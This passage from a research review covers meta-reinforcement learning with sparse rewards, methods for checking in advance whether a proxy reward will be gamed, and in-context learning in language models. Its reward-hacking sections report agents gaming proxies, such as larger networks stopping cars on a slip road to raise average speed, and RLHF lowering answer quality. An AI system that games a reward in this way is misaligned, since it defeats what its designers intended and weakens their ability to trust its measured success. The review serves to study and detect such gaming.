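On new tasks with sparse rewards, MAESN learned faster and reached better policies than MAML and RL². It was the only method that adapted effectively on the ant task. In block pushing, ordinary training from scratch came close to MAESN's final performance but took longer.

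MAESN probably kept working after the switch to sparse rewards because its exploration does not depend on inferring anything from a reward of 0. While every reward is 0, the gradient is also 0, so the distribution over z does not change. The robot keeps sampling new plans from that distribution, and meta-training has shaped those plans to lead to places where goals tend to be. Once a plan succeeds, the inner loop can use the reward to adapt.

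The drawback is that the robot keeps no record of its failures, so it may repeat them. If each plan has a 1 in 10 chance of reaching the goal, the robot needs 10 episodes on average and has a 12% chance of not reaching it within 20. A robot that checked the ten possible places in turn would need 5.5 episodes on average and never more than 10.

The comparison with RL² is harder to interpret. Gupta and colleagues trained every meta-learning method with dense rewards and attribute the weaker results of MAML and RL² to a lack of structured randomness. MAML's poor exploration supports this explanation, since its network does not take reward as an input. But if RL² received the dense reward as an input, as its design normally requires, that input changed from distances to zeros at test time, which may also have contributed to its weaker results.

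A flaw in the dense reward can carry over into the policy MAESN learns, because that reward determines which plans the policy learns to associate with z. If the training reward had drawn the ant into dead ends near the goals, its plans at test time would also lead to dead ends. The inner loop could not correct those plans, because the ant would receive no reward there.

### PEARL's sparse navigation test

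Rakelly and colleagues compared PEARL with MAESN in the semicircle test described earlier, using 100 goals for training and another 100 for testing. The reward radius was either 0.2 or 0.8. PEARL began to adapt after five episodes on average and ended with higher returns than MAESN. It also needed about 1 million steps of meta-training, compared with about 100 million for MAESN. A version of PEARL that used a single estimate of z, with no uncertainty, failed to solve the task because it could not try a different goal in each episode.

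PEARL's encoder takes rewards as input, so it matters which reward it received in training. Rakelly and colleagues meta-trained PEARL with a dense reward but do not say whether the encoder received it. Their pseudocode stores one reward with each transition and draws the data for both the encoder and the policy from the same store, which suggests that both used the dense reward. *Hindsight Task Relabelling* (Packer, Abbeel and Gonzalez, NeurIPS 2021) reproduces this set-up as a baseline and describes it as never training on the sparse reward.

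If so, PEARL's success is surprising. In Packer and colleagues' version, the dense reward is the negative of the distance to the goal, so a reward of 0 means the robot has arrived. An encoder trained on these rewards should mistake the sparse rewards of 0 from an empty stretch of the semicircle for a sign that the goal is there, and PEARL should keep going back. Yet the PEARL baseline adapted well with sparse rewards. Either the encoder received sparse rewards at some point in training, or it generalised much better than this argument predicts. The result is therefore weak evidence that a policy trained to use distances can adapt without them.

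A flaw in the dense reward could still affect PEARL whichever reward the encoder received, because the dense reward trained both the policy and the return-predicting network whose errors determine what z encodes.

### Relabelling failed episodes

Packer and colleagues wanted to meta-train without any dense distance reward. Their method, Hindsight Task Relabelling (HTR), extends the hindsight replay described earlier to meta-RL. Built on PEARL, it adds these steps to meta-training:

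1. Choose one stored episode, which may contain only zero rewards.
2. Pick a position that the robot reached during it and treat that position as the goal.
3. Recalculate the episode's sparse rewards for the new goal.
4. Train the encoder and the policy on the result, as if it came from a real task.

Ordinary hindsight replay can give every transition a different goal because the policy receives the goal as an input. In meta-RL, the encoder has to infer the goal from several transitions together, so those transitions must share the same goal. Hindsight Task Relabelling (HTR) therefore takes each relabelled batch from a single episode.

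Packer and colleagues tested HTR on a point robot, a wheeled robot and an ant, with 100 training tasks and 100 test tasks each. They placed the goals far enough away that random movement would rarely reach them. PEARL learned no useful strategy from the sparse reward alone. With HTR, it adapted to the test tasks about as well as the version trained on dense rewards.

The advantage of meta-training on dense rewards depends on how hard the goal is to find by chance. In the point-robot task, PEARL learned from the sparse reward alone when the goals were 1 unit from the start, but failed when they were 2 units away. A reward zone of radius 0.2 spans about 13% of the closer semicircle and 6% of the farther one, and a random walk takes roughly four times as many steps to travel twice as far. Designers may not need a dense reward, then, if they can begin with tasks that random exploration sometimes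 solves.

Relabelling also introduces a distortion. Early in training the robot reaches only nearby positions, so its relabelled goals are nearby too, and the best way to search for them may differ from the best way to search for the real ones. Packer and colleagues found that relabelling a small share of the batches, often 10% or 30%, worked best. With 50% or 80%, the relabelled goals settled at an average distance of 0.5 units, while the real goals were 2 units away. They suggest either shrinking the share to zero during training or relabelling only tasks in which the robot has never found a reward, though their own experiments needed neither safeguard.

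HTR uses no distance reward, so a flawed one cannot affect it, but other dense terms still can. The wheeled-robot and ant tasks make only the goal reward sparse and keep the penalties for effort and contact, along with a bonus for survival. HTR also needs a rule for deciding which task a failed episode would have solved. This is easy when the task is to reach a position, but much harder when a robot has to take an object out of a drawer, because a random episode rarely completes any version of that task.

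### Exploration bonuses in HyperX

HyperX, the extension of VariBAD described earlier, keeps the sparse reward and adds exploration bonuses during meta-training (Zintgraf, Feng and colleagues, 2021, *Exploration in Approximate Hyper-State Space for Meta Reinforcement Learning*).

They illustrate the difficulty with a treasure hidden in tall grass. The agent can search the grass, or it can climb a mountain, see the treasure from the top and walk straight to it. Climbing is better on average, but climbing halfway takes time and reveals nothing. Existing methods often learned to search the grass instead, because they did not complete the climb often enough to learn its value.

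HyperX calculates one bonus with two networks. A fixed network with random weights turns each combination of state and belief into a list of numbers, and a second network learns to predict that list. The prediction is poor for unfamiliar combinations, so HyperX uses its squared error as a bonus for novelty. Because the agent can have an unfamiliar belief in a familiar state, this bonus also encourages it to try new ways of gathering information.

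At the start of training, the encoder has hardly any informative rewards to learn from, so its beliefs mean little. HyperX therefore adds another bonus, equal to the decoder's error in predicting the current reward and state. On sparse Meta-World tasks, HyperX did much better than MetaCURE, a method with a separate exploration policy, even though MetaCURE had more time to explore.

The encoder receives only the environment's reward, and the bonuses go into the score that trains the policy. The inputs therefore have the same meaning in training and at test, and no hand-designed distance reward can distort the strategy. The bonuses could still distort it if training ends too soon after they fade to zero for the policy to stop seeking novelty.

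### Adapting without any reward

A policy can also avoid a mismatch between rewards by adapting without them. *NoRML* (Yang, Caluwaerts and colleagues, 2019) changes MAML's inner loop for robots that lose their reward sensors when they leave the laboratory. MAML's update relies on the *advantage* of each action, an estimate of how much better it turned out than the policy's usual behaviour in that state. NoRML replaces this estimate with the output of a network that receives only the state, the action and the next state.

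The outer loop uses the true reward to train this network to produce numbers that make the update work well, whether or not they match the real advantages. NoRML also learns a fixed offset that it adds to the policy's weights during adaptation, so the policy that explores can differ from the policy that performs the task.

NoRML suits changes that show up in the robot's movement. If a fault makes the command "right" move the robot upwards, a few transitions reveal it, and the robot needs no reward to adjust. Yang and colleagues tested NoRML on a point robot with rotated actions, a pole-balancing cart with a biased sensor, and a half-cheetah with wiring errors. It adapted after a single trial and did better than MAML.

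NoRML would not help the robot with a hidden goal, because its update depends on the transitions, which stay the same when the goal moves. Changing the reward at test cannot misdirect the update, but only because the update does not use that reward. If the outer loop used a flawed dense reward, the flaw would pass into the learned advantage, and the robot would have no reward at test that could reveal it.

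### Learning the dense reward itself

A meta-learner can learn a dense reward that helps with new tasks, which avoids having to design one for every task. Zou, Ren and colleagues meta-learned a potential function in *Learning Task-Distribution Reward Shaping with Meta-Learning* (AAAI 2021). The ideal potential is the best achievable return from each state, which differs from task to task.

Earlier work fitted a single potential to the values from all the training tasks. Suppose the tasks share a corridor whose ends are ten cells apart, with a goal worth 10 at the left end in half the tasks and at the right end in the other half. With a discount of 0.95, the average value is about 8.3 next to either end and 8.1 in the middle, so the fitted potential gives the agent almost no guidance. Zou and colleagues instead used MAML to learn a starting potential that adapts quickly. In a new task, their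 method alternates between training the agent on the shaped reward and moving the potential towards the agent's latest value estimates.

In reported experiments, reinforcement learning with a learned shaping potential was faster than earlier methods for learning shaping rewards across tasks, and did better than hand-designed shaping in grid mazes. It also did better than Rainbow, a strong conventional algorithm, in CoinRun. The potential can guide the agent before it finds its first sparse reward, but the agent still learns the new task by ordinary reinforcement learning, which takes more than the few episodes RL² needs.

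This method limits the damage from a flawed reward more than the others do. If the training tasks used a bad dense reward, the learned potential would reflect it and could slow learning. But when the new task has different actions, Zou and colleagues keep the potential fixed. If the potential is zero at the end of each episode, as is usual, the 1999 theorem then guarantees that it cannot change the best policy for the new task's own reward. The protection is weaker while the potential is still adapting.

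Pappalardo, Santos and Ramele (2024), in *Black Box Meta-Learning Intrinsic Rewards*, removed the potential form and let a recurrent network choose the reward at every step. For each task, an untrained policy learns from these rewards for 4,000 steps, or eight episodes. The outer loop then adjusts the recurrent network to raise the dense return that such policies earn. The network never receives the dense reward. Its inputs include the states, the actions and a sparse reward, which is −0.2 at the end of a failed episode and

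1 − 0.7 × (steps taken / 500)

on first reaching the goal. Success at step 100 therefore gives 0.86, and success at the last step gives 0.3.

Pappalardo and colleagues tested this on Meta-World tasks such as closing a door and pressing a button, with 50 training variations and 50 test variations of each. After 4,000 training steps, policies trained on the learned rewards succeeded more often than policies trained on the hand-designed dense reward. However, they did only three training runs with the learned rewards. Because 4,000 steps is also very little for an untrained policy, the result applies to early learning and doesn't show which reward is better over longer training.

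The network receives sparse rewards during both meta-training and testing, so its inputs stay sparse at test. However, the outer loop scores it by dense return, so if the dense reward can be gamed, the network will learn to train policies that game it. The researchers measured success separately from return, so gaming would appear as a high return with few successes.

### Two versions of Meta-World's rewards

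Several of these experiments depend on the rewards written for Meta-World, the robot-arm benchmark. McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues (2025) explain in *Meta-World+* that the benchmark has had two sets of dense rewards, V1 and V2, and that published results often mix them.

Meta-World's original designers first wrote a reward for the pick-and-place task, which guided the arm to reach an object, grasp it and carry it to a target. They adapted this reward to the other tasks, for example by keeping only the part for reaching. In the pick-and-place task, the V1 reward starts slightly below zero and rises to about 1,200 per step on success. The developers later rewrote the rewards so that V2 runs from 0 to 10 in every task. According to *Context Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Neuromodulation* (2021), they did this after users reported problems with the original functions, and the change explains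 why its own baseline results differ from those in the first Meta-World paper.

Reward scale matters when one learner trains on many tasks. If the reward for success is 1,200 per step in one task and 10 in another, a 1% improvement in the first adds more to the average return than solving the second completely.

McLean and colleagues first examined multi-task learning, in which the policy is told which task it faces. They reran three methods on ten tasks with each set of rewards and compared the success rates with those in a 2024 publication:

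| Method | Published | V1 rewards | V2 rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft Modularization | 71.8% | 71.4% | 84.9% |
| PaCo | 85.4% | 26.2% | 73.6% |
| MOORE | 88.7% | 61.4% | 83.2% |

MOORE's published score is 17 points higher than Soft Modularization's. With the same rewards for both, Soft Modularization leads by 10 points on V1 and by about 2 on V2. Soft Modularization's published score is close to its V1 result, whereas MOORE's came from V2, so much of MOORE's published lead reflects an easier reward. On 50 tasks, MOORE's published lead of 12 points shrinks to less than 1 with either reward version. Differences between implementations may also contribute, since PaCo's published score is higher than its score in either rerun.

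In the meta-RL experiments, MAML and RL² were trained on 10 or 45 tasks and tested on five others after ten episodes of adaptation. MAML performed about equally well with the V1 and V2 rewards. RL² matched MAML with V2 but did much worse with V1. A researcher using V1 would therefore conclude that MAML is the better algorithm, but would find no significant difference with V2.

McLean and colleagues think the likely cause is that RL², unlike MAML, receives the raw reward as an input. In their implementation, the quantities used to update the weights stay moderate with either version of the rewards. The size of a reward can therefore damage a learned adaptation strategy even when training and test use the same reward. Switching versions between training and test would be harder for RL², because a policy trained on V2 would never have received a reward above 10 and could then receive one of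 1,200. Meta-World+ lets users select either version, so researchers could measure how much performance drops after a switch.

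## Can a designer tell in advance that a reward will be gamed?

OpenAI's researchers learned that their boat-racing reward was faulty by training an agent on it and watching the boat circle. Checking the reward beforehand would take less computation and, for a robot that works near people, be much safer. Most proposed checks compare the true reward with a *proxy*, any reward designers train on in its place.

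### Rewards that cannot be hacked

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call two reward functions *hackable* if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

where J₁ and J₂ are the expected returns under the two rewards. Switching from one policy to the other then raises the proxy return and lowers the true return. If no such policies exist, the rewards are *unhackable*, and an increase in the proxy return can never reduce the true return.

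Suppose a robot can clean the attic, the bedroom, both or neither. The true reward is 1 for the attic and 2 for the bedroom, but the proxy gives 1 for each. The proxy scores cleaning only the attic the same as cleaning only the bedroom, but it never reverses the true ranking of any two of these four options.

The proxy becomes hackable once the robot can act at random. Always cleaning only the attic earns 1 under both rewards. Cleaning only the bedroom, 90% of the time, earns 0.9 under the proxy and 1.8 under the true reward. Switching from the bedroom policy to the attic policy therefore raises the proxy reward and lowers the true reward. Raising the proxy's reward for the bedroom to 1.9 doesn't solve the problem, because cleaning the bedroom 51% of the time still earns less than cleaning the attic under the proxy and more under the true reward. The proxy is safe only if its rewards for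 the attic and the bedroom are in a ratio of exactly 1 to 2, as they are in the true reward.

Skalse and colleagues prove that, over all stochastic policies, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank every policy identically or if one of them gives every policy the same return. Potential-based shaping passes this test because it preserves the ranking. The raw 1/d bonus fails it, even when the goal is worth 30 and entering it is the best policy in the original corridor. A robot that waits at d = 1 still scores 20, more than the roughly 15 scored by one that wanders off to d = 10 before coming back to enter the goal.

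Restricting the robot to a finite set of policies makes the test easier to pass. As long as at least two of the policies behave differently, there is an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward. The deterministic policies of a finite MDP form such a set, which is why the proxy worked for the four cleaning options. Designers could more realistically consider only policies that score well on the proxy, or only policies that act almost deterministically, but neither restriction helps because both still allow small random mixtures like the one above.

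Skalse and colleagues accept that their definition may be too strict, because it counts pairs of policies that training would never find. A reward that is hackable by this definition may therefore never be gamed in practice. In their example, a robot learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to learn a policy that solves climate change, so it hardly matters that the dishwashing reward ranks that policy too low.

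### When more capable agents do worse

An early attempt to measure how often gaming occurs came from Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They used four simulated environments: road traffic, the response to a COVID outbreak, insulin treatment for a diabetic patient, and the Atari game Riverraid. For these they wrote nine proxies, which they sorted into three kinds:

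- **Misweighting:** the proxy has the right ingredients in the wrong proportions, such as too small a penalty for changing lanes.
- **Ontological:** the proxy uses a different measure of the same idea, such as average speed in place of commuting time.
- **Scope:** the proxy covers only part of the problem, such as speed near one junction.

Agents were trained on each proxy with networks of different sizes, up to four orders of magnitude apart in some environments. In five of the nine cases, larger networks earned more proxy reward and less true reward. Three of these cases were in traffic, one in the COVID simulation and one in insulin treatment.

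In one traffic task, the agent controlled cars that were joining a motorway, and the proxy was the average speed of all vehicles. Small networks merged their cars, which slowed the others a little. Larger networks stopped their cars on the slip road, so the many cars on the motorway moved faster, but the people in the stopped cars never arrived. In the COVID task, the proxy left out political cost, and larger networks imposed restrictions before the public could see any sign of an outbreak.

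In four of the five cases, the true reward fell abruptly at a particular network size. A designer who had tested only smaller networks would have had little warning. Checking the correlation between the proxy and true rewards would not have helped much either, because it was positive in most cases where the agent gamed the proxy. It was negative only in the task with average speed.

Larger networks sometimes did harm, but in one version of Riverraid they flew better and raised both the proxy reward and the true reward. The proxy rewarded the agent for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and the true reward was the game score. Some agents, however, found a bug that kept the plane motionless at the start.

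Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad policies without using the true reward, by comparing each policy's actions with those of a trusted one. They scored each detector by how often it ranked a problematic policy as more suspicious than an acceptable one (guessing would score 50%). The highest score on any task was 88.9%, but every detector scored below 60% on at least one task. The experiments used small networks, including a trusted traffic policy with a single hidden layer of four units. They also covered only nine hand-picked proxies, so the results don't show how common gaming is elsewhere.

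### Proxies that stop tracking the true reward

A designer who chooses average speed as a proxy is usually thinking of ordinary driving, where faster traffic means shorter journeys. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) builds its definition of reward hacking on this observation. The definition starts from a *base policy*, such as a model of human driving. A proxy is *r-correlated* if it has a positive correlation r with the true reward over the states and actions that the base policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

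This is easier to satisfy than unhackability, since the two rewards may differ by any amount in situations that the base policy never reaches. It also sets a threshold for hacking, so a policy that improves only slightly on human driving does not count as hacking, even though the result is disappointing.

The definition leads to a bound on the change in true reward:

true gain ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) χ²)]

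Both gains are in standard deviations under the base policy. χ² measures how far the new policy's *occupancy*, the discounted share of time it spends in each state and action, has moved from the base policy's. Suppose r is 0.8 and training raises the proxy by 2 standard deviations. If χ² is 4, the true reward has risen by at least 1 standard deviation. If χ² is 25, the true reward may have fallen by as much as 1.25 standard deviations.

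Laidlaw and colleagues therefore propose subtracting a penalty of λ√χ² from the proxy return during training. In theory, λ should be the proxy's standard deviation times √(1 − r²), so a proxy that correlates more strongly with the true reward needs a smaller penalty.

Developers already use a similar penalty in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a language model on a reward learned from people's judgements. That penalty usually compares action probabilities, and it uses a different measure, the KL divergence. Laidlaw and colleagues argue that both choices are weak. In insulin treatment, for example, a policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step can look normal when judged by its actions, but comparing occupancies reveals that the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range.

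The KL divergence also grows slowly when a policy does something the base policy rarely does. If a policy spends half its time in a situation where the base policy spends 1%, χ² is about 24 and the KL divergence is about 1.6. If the base policy spends 0.1% of its time there, χ² rises to about 249, but the KL divergence rises only to about 2.8.

They tested the penalties in five environments, three of them adapted from Pan and colleagues. The table shows the median true reward across five training runs, and higher is better.

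| Policy | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Glucose (thousands) | RLHF | Tomato-watering grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| Proxy, KL on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| Proxy, χ² on occupancy | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 16.94 | 9.17 |
| Trained on true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | Not run | 8.54 |

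Every policy ended up worse than the base policy without a penalty and better than it with the χ² penalty. The gain with the penalty was about 85% of the gain from training on the true reward in the traffic and glucose tasks, but only 11% in the pandemic task. Staying close to a mediocre base policy prevents disasters but also rules out some good policies.

The glucose task also shows that whether a policy counts as reward hacking depends on what the designer wants. Pan and colleagues treated cost as the true reward and health risk as the proxy, whereas Laidlaw and colleagues treated health as the true reward and used a proxy that favoured cheap treatment. A policy that gives little insulin could therefore be good behaviour by Pan's true reward but hacking by Laidlaw's.

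A designer who uses the bound still needs to measure some true rewards. Estimating r requires them for the base policy's behaviour, and the table uses the penalty size that worked best for each method, which Laidlaw and colleagues could identify only by measuring true reward.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses feedback to correct a proxy reward and proves, under its assumptions, that the corrected reward is not hackable in Laidlaw and colleagues' sense. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* proves that a sufficiently low error in a learned reward guarantees a small worst-case loss. But an error that looks low on the training data may be too high, because optimisation moves the policy into situations the data did not cover. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example in which RLHF lowers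 the rate of acceptable answers even though the learned reward looked predictive in training.

### Measuring the distance between two rewards

A correlation between raw rewards can mislead in the other direction too. Potential-based shaping can make a reward look completely different while leaving the ranking of policies unchanged. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, designed a distance called EPIC that ignores such differences. It first replaces each reward R(s, a, s′) with

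R(s, a, s′) + E[ γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′) ]

where the capital letters stand for states and actions drawn at random. Suppose a designer adds shaping and gives state s a higher potential. The reward for leaving s falls, but so does the average reward for leaving s, which the formula subtracts, so the change cancels. The term γR(s′, A, S′) cancels the potential of s′ in the same way, and the last term removes any constant.

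EPIC then calculates the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards over a chosen set of transitions. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), which is 0 for rewards that rise and fall together, about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for opposites. Because correlation doesn't depend on scale, multiplying a reward by ten doesn't change its distance from another.

Gleave and colleagues prove that a small distance between the true reward and the reward a designer optimises limits how much true reward the designer loses, even in an environment with different dynamics. But the limit can be very loose. In a corridor of ten cells with two actions and a discount of 0.95, the general formula gives a limit larger than the worst possible loss when the distance is only 0.01.

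They also tested whether the distance predicts results in practice. In their task, a simulated point had to go round a wall to reach a goal. They trained policies from scratch on several rewards, then scored the policies with the true reward. The test maze had the wall in a different place. They computed the distances below in the training maze, using either random movement or a mix of random and expert movement.

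| Reward used for training | Distance, random movement | Distance, mixture | True return, training maze | True return, test maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.00 | 0.00 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Learned from reward labels | 0.04 | 0.03 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Learned from preferences | 0.07 | 0.06 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| Learned from demonstrations, states only | 0.57 | 0.40 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| Learned from demonstrations, states and actions | 0.78 | 0.89 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
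| "Mirage" | 0.02 | 0.40 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

For the four learned rewards, a small distance corresponded to a good return, even in the new maze. The researchers built the Mirage reward to defeat the test. It matches the true reward everywhere except near one distant spot, where it is higher than at the goal. Random movement rarely reaches that spot, so Mirage looked closer to the true reward than any of the learned ones, yet a policy trained on it did about as badly as the worst of them. The mixture revealed the difference because it visited more of the maze.

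A designer checking a distance reward faces the same difficulty, because EPIC can expose a place where the robot could collect reward without finishing only if the sampled transitions include that place. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* points out that sampling very widely makes EPIC rely on a learned reward's values for transitions unlike those it was trained on, where the values may be wrong. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) studies the related case where few transitions are available.

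*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) proposes a family of distances between rewards with stronger guarantees than EPIC. If an action leads to two outcomes with equal probability, rewards of 2 and 0 are worth the same on average as rewards of 1 and 1. STARC distances treat these as equal, but EPIC may not. A STARC distance is zero exactly when two rewards rank all policies identically, so it gives a graded version of the yes-or-no test for unhackability.

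If the proxy reward is used to choose between any two policies, the true return lost, as a fraction of the full range of true returns, is at most a constant times the STARC distance between the proxy and the true reward. For some pair of policies, the loss is also at least a smaller constant times that distance. The worst-case loss is therefore small if and only if the distance is small. This lower bound cannot hold for a distance that ignores the environment's dynamics, because in some environments actions make no difference and every policy earns the same return.

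STARC's disadvantage is that it depends on the dynamics of one environment, so a designer has to recalculate it before moving a policy to another. In a comparison of 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, its correlation with the actual loss was 0.86, against 0.78 for EPIC. It was less exact in Reacher, a continuous robot-arm task, where Skalse and colleagues estimated a distance of 0.90 between a reward and a potential-shaped copy, although the correct distance is 0. The estimated distances were still in a sensible order, at 1.26 for a reward that added a second target and 1.71 for the opposite reward.

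### Learned rewards in a changed environment

When designers learn a reward from demonstrations, they cannot tell from good behaviour alone whether they have recovered the true reward or a potential-shaped version of it. The difference doesn't matter in the training environment, but it can matter when the dynamics change, as Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) explain in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

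Suppose action A leads to state x, with a potential of 10, and action B leads to state y, with a potential of 0. With a discount of 0.95, the learned reward adds 9.5 for taking A and subtracts 9.5 when the robot leaves x. A fault then swaps the effects of the two actions. If the learned reward depends only on the state and the action, it still adds 9.5 for A, but A now leads to y, where nothing is subtracted. B now leads to x, where the robot loses 9.5 that it never gained. The shaping therefore favours A by 19, so the robot would choose A even if B were worth up to 19 more in true reward.

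The remedy is to learn a reward that depends only on the state. Fu and colleagues prove that if such a reward produces the best policy in training, it will do so under any dynamics, provided that the true reward also depends only on the state and the environment meets a technical condition on how its states connect. Their method, AIRL, learns this reward alongside a separate shaping term that captures the potential. In their experiments, the learned reward transferred to environments with different dynamics where methods that ignored shaping failed.

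A penalty for effort depends on the action, so many robot tasks fall outside the theorem. The theorem also assumes that learning succeeds. Policies trained from scratch on the reward from AIRL (the "states only" row in the maze table) did badly even in the original maze. The policy AIRL trained alongside the reward scored −5.4 there. Gleave and colleagues infer that the reward was reasonable on the paths this policy took and wrong elsewhere.

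### Tuning a reward by trial and error

Designers seldom calculate any of these distances. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) describe how experts usually replace a sparse measure of success with a dense reward and adjust it until training works. They observed experts doing this under controlled conditions and found evidence of overfitting, meaning that a reward can suit the learning algorithm used to tune it and work less well with another. The progress reward described earlier has a similar weakness, because it can be safe at one discount factor and unsafe at a slightly higher one.

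Booth and colleagues also found that experts tend to judge each state and action separately, although the algorithm maximises the total reward. In the corridor, the reward of 1 for standing beside the goal can add up over time to more than the 10 for entering it, even though the two values seem sensibly ordered. A designer can catch this mistake with little effort before training by writing down a few whole episodes, including loops and long waits, and comparing their returns.

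### What the checks require

Nearly every check needs some access to the true reward, but the amount varies. Proving that a proxy is unhackable requires the true ranking of every policy. EPIC needs true rewards for a broad sample of transitions, and STARC also needs experience of the environment's dynamics. Laidlaw and colleagues' correlation is the easiest to estimate because it needs true rewards only for the base policy's behaviour, but it gives no information about the situations where hacking usually occurs. AIRL needs good demonstrations instead of reward values, and Pan and colleagues' detectors need a policy that someone has already judged acceptable. Potential-based shaping is the exception because a designer can verify it from the formula and the way episodes end.

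Pan, Laidlaw, Gleave and Fu, with their respective colleagues, all trained ordinary policies in their experiments, and the STARC comparison used the best policies for small random environments. The transfer paper *Skill-Based Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Reward Matching* (2022) uses EPIC as a training objective when reusing learned skills, which differs from checking a reward for a meta-learned policy.

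The results may not carry over to meta-learned policies, because a distance between rewards describes policies optimised for each reward. An RL² policy with fixed weights receives the new reward as an input and is never optimised for it. The EPIC distance between 1/d and 1/(2d) is zero, but a robot that learned to triangulate from 1/d walked past its goal when the reward was halved. Tripling the reward also leaves the EPIC distance at zero, but it made a MAML-style update overshoot.

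Designers could still apply these checks to the outer loop by treating the whole history as the state, as in a BAMDP. A low distance would then be evidence that meta-training on the proxy favours the right learning procedure for the training tasks. To see how that procedure responds to an unfamiliar reward, they would have to run it on one and score the result with the true reward.

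## Do language models that adapt in context fail in the same ways?

A language model can change its behaviour during a conversation while its weights stay fixed. If its program fails a test, for example, it can read the error message and try another approach. In this respect it resembles an RL² policy. The hidden state corresponds to the model's *context*, which is the text it has received and written so far, and the outer loop corresponds to the developers' reinforcement learning on many tasks.

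An RL² policy receives the last reward at every step, whereas a language model seldom receives a numerical reward and has to infer what counts as success from instructions, error messages and users' comments. That makes it more like AdA, which received a description of its goal, or like the policies that adapt without any reward. Leike's essay *What is inner alignment?* compares those reward-free policies to a language model given a few-shot prompt, which contains a few worked examples of a new task. If developers use reinforcement learning to make a model better at following such prompts, it may infer the wrong goal from an unfamiliar prompt and then plan competently to achieve it.

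A language model also starts reinforcement learning with broad knowledge from text. The bandit policy that failed when one arm began to give a reward of 5 had only received rewards of 0 or 1, but a language model has read about prizes of many sizes. This knowledge should make it less brittle. It also makes failures of transfer harder to identify, because nobody can list everything the model's training covered to show that a test task lies outside it.

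Standard reinforcement learning for language models scores each attempt separately, so it does not directly reward a model for using one attempt to prepare for the next.

### Learning from failed attempts

In *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) instead trained a language model on whole trials. Their method, LaMer, gives the model up to three attempts at a task. After each failure, the model writes a reflection on what went wrong and a plan for the next attempt. Both stay in its context, along with a record of the failed attempt. The outer loop adds up the rewards from all the attempts, but counts a success on the second as 0.6 of a success on the first, and a success on the third as 0.36. A failed attempt can therefore earn credit if it helps a later one succeed.

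They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on Sokoban (a box-pushing puzzle), MineSweeper and Webshop (a simulated online shop). The table compares LaMer with the strongest ordinary reinforcement learning method they tested, which used the same number of attempts per update. The figures are the percentages of tasks solved within one or three attempts.

| Task | Ordinary RL, one attempt | Ordinary RL, three attempts | LaMer, one attempt | LaMer, three attempts |
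|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 41.6 | 44.1 | 42.4 | 55.9 |
| MineSweeper | 52.0 | 55.1 | 44.1 | 74.4 |
| Webshop | 73.4 | 75.2 | 67.8 | 89.1 |

In MineSweeper and Webshop, LaMer did worse on the first attempt and much better by the third, as expected of a policy that explores before it settles. Its performance depended heavily on the written reflections. On Sokoban, success fell to 34.8% when the context held only the record of earlier attempts, but was 56.4% with only the reflections, slightly higher than with both. The model's own summary therefore carries much of the information between attempts that a hidden state carries in RL², and a summary that misstates the goal could mislead every later attempt.

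Jiang and colleagues also tested transfer in ALFWorld, a set of household tasks described in text. They trained on four kinds of task and tested on two others, cooling an object and moving two objects. LaMer succeeded on 81.0% of the cooling tasks and 50.2% of the two-object tasks, compared with 58.1% and 36.0% for ordinary reinforcement learning. In harder versions of Sokoban and MineSweeper, both methods did worse, but LaMer still outperformed ordinary reinforcement learning.

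In these results, the learned adaptation strategy transferred fairly well, but the new tasks still rewarded the model for following the instructions. A test closer to the bandit with changed payouts would keep the online shop, change which purchases earn reward, and leave the model to discover the change from its scores. Jiang and colleagues did not run such a test.

### A bonus for progress

*Optimizing Test-Time Compute via Meta Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (Qu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) applies meta-RL within a single answer. A model that reasons at length about a maths problem often tries one approach, checks it and starts another. The paper treats each stretch of reasoning as an episode. The outcome reward is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise, so on its own it does not distinguish useful episodes from wasted ones.

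Their method, meta reinforcement fine-tuning (MRT), adds a dense bonus for progress. After an episode, they interrupt the reasoning and make the model give its best answer. Repeating this gives an estimate of p_j, the probability of a correct answer after j episodes. The bonus for episode j is

p_j − p_(j−1)

An episode that repeats earlier work and leaves the probability unchanged earns no bonus. Over an answer with k episodes, the bonuses telescope to p_k − p_0, as they do with a potential. The starting probability p_0 depends only on the problem, but p_k depends on what the model wrote, so the bonus does not meet the condition that the potential be zero at the end.

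This leftover term is harmless if the interrupted model answers as the trained model would, because p_k is then the expected outcome reward and the bonus only counts the true reward a second time. If a different model supplies the forced answers, the term rewards reasoning that helps that other model.

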